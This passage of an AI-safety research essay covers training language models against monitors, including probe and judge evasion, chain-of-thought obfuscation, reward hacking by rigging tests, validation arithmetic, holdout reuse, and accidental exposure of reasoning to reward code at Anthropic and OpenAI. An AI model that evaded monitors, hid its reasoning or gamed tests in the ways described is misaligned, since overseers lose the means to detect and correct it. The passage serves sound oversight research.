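A strong KL penalty reduced lying when recall was intermediate. At about 70 percent recall, policies with a KL coefficient below 0.05 mostly told undetected lies, but lying fell toward zero as the coefficient rose. At about 90 percent recall, the coefficient made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, because developers now train reasoning models with smaller and smaller KL penalties.

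The experiment always measured detection with the original model's activations, so drift couldn't affect the results and all the evasion was in the text. Many of the undetected lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms. The 70 percent figure is unlikely to hold in general, because the experiment used one data set and models that already had training in honesty, and some results come from only two seeds.

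### Rewards that conflict

Chain-of-thought monitors raise a further problem, because a model can change its reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that training against such a monitor can cause this. As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* summarizes their finding, the trained model's reasoning can contain bad behavior the monitor can't detect.

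Josh Levy, whose criticism appears in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that the experiment made this outcome especially likely. The monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to clean up its reasoning and could keep cheating in its code. The OpenAI researchers chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning alone, and they acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural.

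Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict such failures in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, whose abstract the same post quotes. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts can relate in three ways:

- Aligned parts support each other. An example might be a reward for correct sums plus a reward for writing out the steps. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that this makes the reasoning easier to monitor.
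- Orthogonal parts have little to do with each other, such as a reward for passing tests and a reward for writing the reasoning in plain English. They predict no effect on monitoring.
- Conflicting parts pull against each other. If rigged tests earn full reward and a monitor punishes any mention of rigging, the highest total goes to a model that rigs the tests and doesn't mention it. They predict that this makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

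The examples are illustrations, and a real reward may be hard to classify. Kaufmann and colleagues trained models in several environments and found that conflicting rewards reduced monitorability but were also difficult to optimize. A model trained with such a reward may therefore fail to hide its reasoning.

Kaufmann and colleagues developed the idea for chains of thought, but it seems to apply to Wong and colleagues' experiments too. There, hacks earned the coding reward, but the monitor penalized them. Fixing the flaw in the tests would remove this conflict, whereas easier problems leave it in place but make honest solutions a better way to earn the reward.

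Using several monitors together may make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to put subtle flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the model trained against only an output monitor or only a reasoning monitor, its reasoning helped it succeed. When it trained against both, it couldn't use reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor.

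### The dispute over training on monitors

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to train on signals like these. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so it also optimizes against interpretability.

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, stated the same point as a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tools they use to examine that method. He called breaking this rule "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers rely on those tools to find out that a model is misbehaving. The rule forbids training against probes and monitors of reasoning, but seems to allow training against a judge that reads only final answers. Wong and colleagues found that policies learned to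 evade such judges too.

Steven Byrnes quotes both warnings with approval in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, but makes a limited exception. He thinks the human brain does something similar without the usual harm. On his account, people learn beliefs from prediction errors, and rewards based on those beliefs change only their desires, so the rewards don't push the beliefs toward being misread. An AI system built this way would need separate parts for beliefs and desires, which current language models don't obviously have.

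Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Wong study, defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He adds that some goals may be easier to specify with internals, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He isn't sure that companies should use these methods on their most advanced models, and wants researchers to find out what the methods break.

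Nanda also argues that a monitor doesn't have to be unbreakable, because training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. If the honest route is nearly as easy as the dishonest one, even a fragile monitor may make the dishonest route harder than the honest one. This fits the results with easier coding problems fairly well.

Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. A developer who trains on a model's behavior can still check its chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check its internals. After training on internals, the developer has no held-out detector left. If the bad behavior disappears, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved or its internals have become misleading. Schoen also expects companies to use any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehavior,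 and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

Nanda answered that a lot depended on what "held out detector" meant. Internals are a broad category, and training that breaks one kind of probe may leave another kind working, or a probe for a different concept. He thought researchers could easily show that a method hides misbehavior, but critics would also need to show that the broken tool had been useful. He was more worried about developers who repeatedly retrain a probe during a run, because this puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. After training against a single fixed probe, developers can probably train a new one that works.

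The later results from Wong and colleagues partly support both sides. The drift stayed mostly near the layer with the penalty, as Nanda might have hoped. But the three spare judges failed along with the judge in the reward, so Schoen is right that a developer needs evidence that the held-out detector still works. One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse for held-out detectors than a direct gradient, because a gradient through one probe mostly breaks that probe, whereas learning from rewards might generalize to evading many. The judge results are consistent with this guess but don't test it, because no gradient can pass through a judge's reading of text.

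### What speaks for each choice

Fixing the task is better than any of these uses of a monitor, if the developer can find the flaw. A fixed task needs no penalty, so training doesn't reward the policy for evading the monitor. Someone who knows a hack well enough to build a specialized probe for it often knows enough to close the loophole. Monitors are more useful for hacks nobody has thought of, but their recall is also hardest to estimate for those hacks.

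A penalty makes most sense when honest work can earn more reward than hacking. The developer can check this before training with the arithmetic above, using the policy's solve rate and the monitor's recall on real hacks. They can then repeat the calculation with a much lower recall to allow for evasion. If honest work still earns more, the penalty has a good chance of working. If it doesn't, a capable judge and a loose threshold may help, but false alarms also reduce the expected reward for honest work. I would be especially wary of a proportional penalty at high weight, given how often those runs collapsed.

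Screening suits a probe that the developer wants to use again after training, because it was the only method that prevented drift. But it suppresses hacking less effectively and leaves less training data.

The case for leaving a monitor out of the reward altogether is strongest when there is no good replacement for it. Hacking may then go unchecked, as it did in all ten of the unmonitored coding runs, but the developer is more likely to see it. Daniel Kokotajlo, in comments quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that rewarding only outcomes produces plenty of cheating, but that this is tolerable while the chain of thought still reveals it. The post is more favorable to training against sloppy work and reward hacking than against scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its developers. It recommends against releasing a model caught scheming.

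Many developers will want to use one monitor to penalize the policy during training and hold back another. They should choose a second monitor whose misses overlap little with the first's, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Two judges with the same prompt are a poor pair. A judge and a probe may be better because the judge reads text and the probe reads activations, but a policy that learns to write less obvious hacks could get past both.

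## Using the monitor only to accept or reject finished models

A developer who leaves the monitor out of the reward can still use it for validation, discarding finished models that fail its check. MacDermott argued in March 2025 that this is much safer than training against the monitor, even though both favor models that pass. He was answering the view that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development, which he thought was implausible, or train against the detector, which he thought was doomed to fail.

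### MacDermott's calculation

Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals they intended, but only 10 of every 100 models they might train would be aligned. They have a test that passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |

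Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a passing model is five times as likely to be aligned as one picked at random. Since 18 percent of models pass, the developers should expect to train five or six to get one that passes.

Now suppose they instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes. A small adjustment then turns the 81 failures into passes without making any of them aligned. All 100 models now pass, so a passing model has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The earlier 50 percent figure follows directly from the setup, but he admits that this one isn't strictly mathematical, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

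He compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. One stops passers-by and asks. The first person who can translate the sentence probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and people who speak no French look up the translation on their way over.

MacDermott grants that validation achieves little when few models are aligned and the monitor is poor at distinguishing them from misaligned ones. Suppose 1 percent of models are aligned, and 80 percent of aligned models pass, compared with 40 percent of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 8 aligned and 396 misaligned ones pass, so only about 2 percent of the passing models are aligned.

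### What the calculation assumes

The 50 percent figure holds if each model is an independent draw from a fixed list of recipes and the developers learn nothing from the monitor's verdicts. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met.

One commenter on MacDermott's post objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment might be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some of the ideas work and others don't.

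To show how much this changes the result, the table gives the probability that the first model to pass is aligned. In every column, a model has a 10 percent chance of being aligned before testing. In the "partly correlated" column, either a fifth of the models are aligned or none are, with equal probability. In the last column, there is a 10 percent chance that all the models are aligned; otherwise, none are.

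| Failures before the first pass | Independent | Partly correlated | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | under 0.01% |

Each failure is evidence that the whole list is bad. In the all-or-nothing case, developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get one, and across many such projects 10 percent of the passing models will be aligned, the same as if the developers had never run the test. Anyone judging a validated model should therefore ask how many models failed before it.

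Retesting the survivors may not help either. If the test's errors were random each time, a second round would pass about 8 of the 9 aligned survivors and 1 of the 9 misaligned ones, so a model that passed twice would have about a 90 percent chance of being aligned. But a misaligned model usually passes for a reason, such as misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't recognize. If so, the same 18 models pass again and the chance stays at 50 percent.

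A different test with the same accuracy would raise it to 90 percent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. The failure of Wong and colleagues' three spare judges suggests that this independence is hard to achieve.

### When training on the test does better

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, the reply to MacDermott, accepts his arithmetic but denies that validation always wins. It writes the calculation in terms of odds. If A means that a model is aligned and T that it passes the test, then:

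odds(A given T) = [ P(T given A) / P(T given not A) ] × odds(A)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are even. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the starting odds.

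These made-up cases show that either policy can win:

| Method | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training on the test mostly improves behavior | 40% | 100% | 50% | 2 | 57% |
| Training on the test mostly teaches evasion | 20% | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 24% |

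In the middle row, the test has lost most of its ability to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developers still do better because many more of their models are aligned. If training made the test useless, so that every model passed, training would have to raise the share of aligned models above 50 percent to beat validation.

The reply gives a reason to think that training could raise the share that much. As training goes on, a model's values may become harder to change while its ability to fool a test grows. Pressure to pass an early test, before the model can fake the result, might then produce good values that last. The reply compares this to tests of character that work on children but fail on adults. It therefore suggests that developers who do want to discard models should test them early in training instead of waiting until the end.

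A likelihood ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose a model passes the test if it confesses to few mistakes. A dishonest model may pass because it confesses to none, while a well-meaning model with small flaws fails because it confesses to several. Choosing a model that passes would then be worse than taking the first model without testing it.

MacDermott's argument also depends on developers being willing to discard failed models. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might discard only a few models before giving up on the approach. With an 18 percent pass rate, there is a 55 percent chance that none of three models passes. If the company then released a failed model anyway, the released model would be aligned only about 23 percent of the time overall. That is no better than the bottom row of the table, where training mostly taught evasion.

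The reply's advice is to use a good test on disposable runs to find out which training ideas are bad, then drop them. According to the reply, this works better than drawing again from the same list. That is probably right, but developers who follow the advice are learning from the test's verdicts, so MacDermott's calculation no longer applies.

### Developers as an optimizer

MacDermott acknowledges that real validation is a search. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just one above a threshold. He still thinks that the process involves a lot of random trial and overfits far less than gradient descent does.

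Developers who adjust the recipe after each verdict are iterating against the monitor, and the pressure each verdict applies depends on how they use it. If they respond to a failure only by drawing another recipe at random, the original calculation holds. If they make variations on the highest-scoring recipes, they favor anything that raises the score, including misbehavior that the monitor misses. If they work out why a model misbehaved and try to fix the cause, they may raise the share of aligned models, or they may fix only the part that the monitor can detect.

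Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated the second of these habits, copying what scores well, over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers attached, its effect on an alignment test and its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the test score but has negative value. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. If the two numbers have a correlation of ρ, the share of beliefs that start out deceptive is:

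1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25 percent when the test is unrelated to true value, 17 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and zero when the test is perfect.

In the simplest version, the final test scores averaged about 0.4 whatever the correlation between test score and true value. The true value of the surviving models ranged from about zero with an unrelated test to 0.40 with a perfect one. Developers who watched only the scores would have seen nearly the same success in both cases. With the unrelated test, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 to about 35 percent. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it settled, probably because no new beliefs could appear in this version.

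Eicher later added random changes to the models' beliefs, evaluators that improved over time, and tests that changed as the models did. Only all three together significantly reduced deception without lowering test scores. The "models" in this simulation are lists of random numbers, so it shows what repeated selection can do but not how often that happens to real developers.

### How a reused test set wears out

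Statisticians have studied a closely related problem under the name "adaptive data analysis". A test set, or holdout set, may stop giving a fair estimate of accuracy if people use the result to guide the next model.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant could exploit the scores in a machine-learning competition. The organizers keep a secret list of yes-or-no labels and tell contestants what share of each submission is correct. An attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. With 4,000 labels, the kept lists are right about 50.6 percent of the time on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61 percent, although the attacker has learned nothing that would help on new data.

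The inflation from this attack grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives an error only on the order of √(log k / n) when people choose all k models before seeing any results. For the numbers above, this error is about 4 percentage points.

Honest work can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The researchers followed a common procedure, selecting attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combining them into a classifier. No classifier can average better than 50 percent on new examples of this kind, but one built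 from 500 attributes scored over 63 percent on the holdout set.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what people learn from each look at the data. A program compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The holdout set can stay valid for a very large number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

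The Ladder, a simpler method, reports a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the score can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, it inflated the scores only slightly.

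A pass or fail reveals even less, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that gives only yes-or-no answers. Dwork and colleagues show why this helps. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k such answers, so the answers can lead the developers to at most 2^k different models. If a fluke has probability β for any model chosen in advance, its probability for a model chosen using the answers is at most 2^k·β.

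Suppose the monitor estimates how often a model misbehaves from 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, and a fluke is an estimate at least 10 percentage points too low. A single model chosen in advance has at most an e^−20 chance of a fluke, or about 2 in a billion. Developers who run 20 tests and see only a pass or a fail each time could reach at most about a million different models, so the chance of any fluke is still at most about 0.2 percent. If they follow a fixed plan and stop at the first pass, they test each new model only after all the previous ones have failed. They could then test only 20 different models, and the chance is at most about 4 in 100 million. Dwork and colleagues extend this reasoning to cases in between, where most results are the same, with a few exceptions.

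Testing models on new prompts protects only against bad luck in the choice of prompts. If a monitor misses some type of misbehavior on every prompt, a million new prompts will give the same wrong verdict. The risk then depends on how often a recipe produces a misaligned model that passes. In MacDermott's example, this happens in 9 percent of runs, and restricting the developers to one-word verdicts doesn't reduce it. If it happened in 1 of every 1,000 runs for every recipe the developers might try, ten runs would carry at most a 1 percent risk of producing such a model. The main advantage of validation over a penalty in the reward is that it tests the monitor only once per run, while a penalty tests it on something like 100,000 answers in a single run.

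### The record on ImageNet and Kaggle

Reused test sets have lasted far better in practice than the worst-case theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection and labeling procedures as closely as they could. By then, researchers had been tuning models to the old test sets for almost ten years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test sets and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

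The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused the drop in accuracy. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made them drop more, but they dropped less. An early network for CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5 to 77.5 percent, while the best recent one fell from 98.4 to 95.5. On average, each point gained on the old test brought 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their new ImageNet images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

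*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions. Kaggle splits each test set in two, usually at random. It reports scores on the public part throughout the competition and uses the private part only for the final ranking. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, yet the two scores usually matched closely, and any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had a tiny test set or a split that wasn't random. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper that discusses these findings, concludes that overfitting was not the main problem with reused benchmarks.

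Results for automated searches are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that search for the best training settings and found some overfitting to the validation score in about 40 percent of searches.

One explanation for the good results is that people rarely behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models being tested are similar, so a thousand of them have far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated models would. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 85 percent of images. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been only 62 percent.

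### Whether monitors last as well

The record is reassuring about the risk that developers who test a few dozen models will find one that happens to do well on those particular prompts, but much less so about a monitor's blind spots. Kaggle's private scores came from the same kind of labels as its public scores, and those labels were mostly correct. The equivalent for a monitor would be to run the same monitor on new prompts, where it would miss the same things. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied failed because of blind spots, and their scores kept rising as the answers got worse.

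Models trained with similar recipes offer fewer chances of a lucky score, but they probably also share whatever misbehavior the monitor misses, so they are closer to the all-or-nothing case than to independent draws.

The ImageNet result is also weaker evidence about tests that models pass or fail. A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best of several models, but whether a model passes depends on its score. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3 percent on the old ImageNet test and 67.0 percent on the new one. With a pass mark of 70 percent, it would have passed the first and failed the second, even though it ranked 21st on both. The change in the images was also small and accidental, whereas a new training recipe can change how a model misbehaves by much more.

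Language models also differ from image classifiers because, as Eicher notes, they increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass on fresh prompts as easily as on old ones.

A recent experiment on alignment is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, guided by repeated scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic explains that three to five benchmarks defined the score for each failure and that the researchers held others back. The benchmarks tested each failure in different ways, so that a method that overfitted to one would not do well on the rest. Language-model judges graded some of the benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7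 times larger. So a search guided by test scores can find real improvements, at least when the tests are varied. But the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks could already measure, and developers need a monitor most for failures that no benchmark covers.

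## Auditing the reward code for accidental exposure

A developer who decides to keep the chain of thought out of the reward still needs reward code that excludes it. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their reward code had accidentally been reading the chain of thought.

A developer can easily expose a model's reasoning to the reward by accident. Suppose a developer rewards the coding model for passing tests and also has a language model grade the quality of its code. The grader is supposed to read only the final answer, but the program that prepares its input includes the whole transcript. If the reasoning mentions a plan to replace run_tests, the grader may give the code a lower score. The policy then has conflicting rewards, even though nobody added a monitor to the reward.

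### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers. The company's rule was not to train against any monitoring of chains of thought or activations, and it reported two exceptions. In one, a form of screening, it filtered some transcripts from earlier models, using filters with access to the chain of thought, and then trained Mythos Preview to imitate the filtered transcripts.

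The second exception was a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In some cases a preference model (a type of reward model) also received the reasoning. The error was limited to office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for either.

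This wasn't the first such error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes a separate bug that had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward. It affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that bug. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

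Anthropic's August risk report disclosed more cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning, which he describes as lower bounds: 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is below the 8 percent that Anthropic gave in April, possibly because the new estimates count only episodes later used for training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously thought it had removed almost all sources of exposure, and then found more. According to a news item on Webull, a stock-trading site, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1 percent.

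### OpenAI's case

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood received in draft. Some of the language models that graded OpenAI's recent models during training could read those models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of trajectories, the records of single attempts at a task.

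OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, mainly for two reasons. First, seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Second, the models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

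Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence. A large effect had been plausible beforehand, and would probably have shown up in one measure or the other. But two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on, say, 3 percent of trajectories. If so, the comparison couldn't reveal whether the reasoning had changed a grader's verdict in 1 percent of cases.

The monitorability score could also miss the kind of damage that worries Redwood most. Suppose the policy mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories. The policy learns to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reasons as before. A monitor still detects ordinary misbehavior equally well, so the score stays the same. The developers have lost their evidence of the goal, even though the policy may still have that goal.

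OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The staff, or models searching the transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice if one in a thousand mentioned such a goal. Redwood points out they might still not have noticed if something milder had disappeared.

### A tiny share of a very large run

In Redwood's scenario, the grader penalizes 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent of trajectories, which is 1.5 in every 100,000. The review gives this as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1 percent of the affected trajectories.

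Either share may still amount to a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The penalized trajectories would contain 150 million tokens at the lower share and 1.5 billion at the higher one. If a trajectory averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 15,000 or 150,000 trajectories, compared with about 100,000 answers in a whole run by Wong and colleagues. Redwood thinks 1.5 in 10,000 of OpenAI's reinforcement learning plausibly exceeds the amount in almost all the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. That claim is harder to sustain at the corrected, lower share. OpenAI hasn't published the amount because it is commercially sensitive.

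The comparison assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength, and the text term of the policy gradient gives some reason to expect this. Suppose most of the reward depends on the task and a small part depends on the reasoning. If the small part varies one ten-thousandth as much as the total, its average effect on the reasoning is about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the reasoning determined the whole reward. Ten thousand trajectories would then change the reasoning about as much as one trajectory with a reward based on reasoning alone. Redwood expects this to hold for basic policy gradients with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but suspects that the teams training the largest models know much more.

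Multiplying by 0.1 percent may also exaggerate how much rarity protects a behavior. In the idealized training described earlier, each update changes a behavior's share in proportion to that share, so a penalty shrinks a rare behavior by the same factor as a common one. The process is slower in Redwood's scenario because the grader sees the reasoning in only 1.5 percent of trajectories. If those trajectories are otherwise typical, the policy would need about 67 times as much training as if the grader always saw the reasoning. Real training learns from samples, though, and few of them contain a rare behavior.

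OpenAI also ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and that pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change other properties faster, and Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated on a property closer to a rare mention of a misaligned goal.

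### How much harm the exposure did

Anthropic's assessment became more pessimistic between April and August. In April it wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, up from about zero for previous models. On a second test of the same kind, it did about as well as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise on SHADE-Arena alone doesn't show that the exposure caused it.

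Anthropic also tested for hidden meaning in the model's reasoning by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it probably wasn't using the exact wording as a code, at least in mathematics. But this test can't detect reasoning that leaves something out.

According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's chain of thought substantially less monitorable, as reflected in SHADE-Arena. The company saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful, meaning a less accurate account of how the model reached its answers. Mowshowitz thinks that, because of the exposure, people can rely much less on the reasoning of all the affected models, and permanently less on that of future models.

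The effect could reach future models because developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code now wouldn't remove effects already passed on through those transcripts.

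Redwood is less worried about the OpenAI models. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the exposure would otherwise have added. It puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to leave misaligned goals or other worrying content out of their reasoning at roughly 3 percent. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to cause damage. The greater loss would be early evidence that a model has bad goals, which developers could use to decide whether to trust it at all.

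These estimates depend on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood mostly ignored claims that OpenAI gave no evidence for when it reached its favorable verdict. It would not have found the case convincing if it had assumed that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people.

Redwood was harsher about Anthropic, mainly because the errors kept happening. It thinks the largest exposure significantly reduces confidence in Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that the practical consequences are small while models aren't very dangerous. Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its April argument that the risk was low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training. He suspects the main cause is ordinary training on outputs, which can influence reasoning that no grader reads, rather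 than accidental exposure.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, and cited how openly one of them, o3, described its plans to misbehave. OpenAI's disclosure came later. Open reasoning in one model is therefore poor evidence that the reward code for the next one doesn't accidentally expose its reasoning to that pressure, and a developer has to check the code itself.

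### Reading a sample of reward inputs

The simplest audit is to read what the reward code receives. Redwood suggests taking 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model and looking for reasoning in them. Anthropic's largest error exposed 8 percent of episodes, so the chance that 100 random examples would include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.0002. Someone who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the error. The table repeats the calculation for the other exposures and for Anthropic's reported target.

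| Share of episodes exposed | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 bug | 1% | about 30,000 |

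An audit of 100 examples would have missed GPT-5.4 Thinking's exposure about one time in five, and would almost always miss one as small as the earlier Opus 4.6 bug. Few people could read 30,000 transcripts carefully.

Auditors can check fewer examples if they choose them well. Exposure tends to cluster because the bug belongs to a particular environment (a type of task together with its reward code). If each environment exposes the reasoning either in every episode or in none, checking one example from each is enough to find every leak, however rare the environment is in training. Redwood also suggests auditing the most influential parts of training more heavily, such as the end. If an overall exposure of 0.01 percent were all in the last 1 percent of episodes, it would affect 1 percent of those episodes, and checking about 300 of them would be enough to detect it with 95 percent confidence.

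Whoever reads the input also has to know that it shouldn't contain the model's chain of thought. Redwood suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. In that situation, an engineer could see a leaked chain of thought and not recognize it as a mistake.

### Changing only the reasoning

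A program can do most of this audit. Redwood's second proposal is to take random trajectories, change only the chain of thought, and run the reward function again. Suppose the grader gives 2 points out of 10 to rigged code whose chain of thought describes the plan to rig it. The program replaces that reasoning with reasoning about honest work and leaves the code unchanged. If the grader now gives 7 points, the reasoning must have affected the reward.

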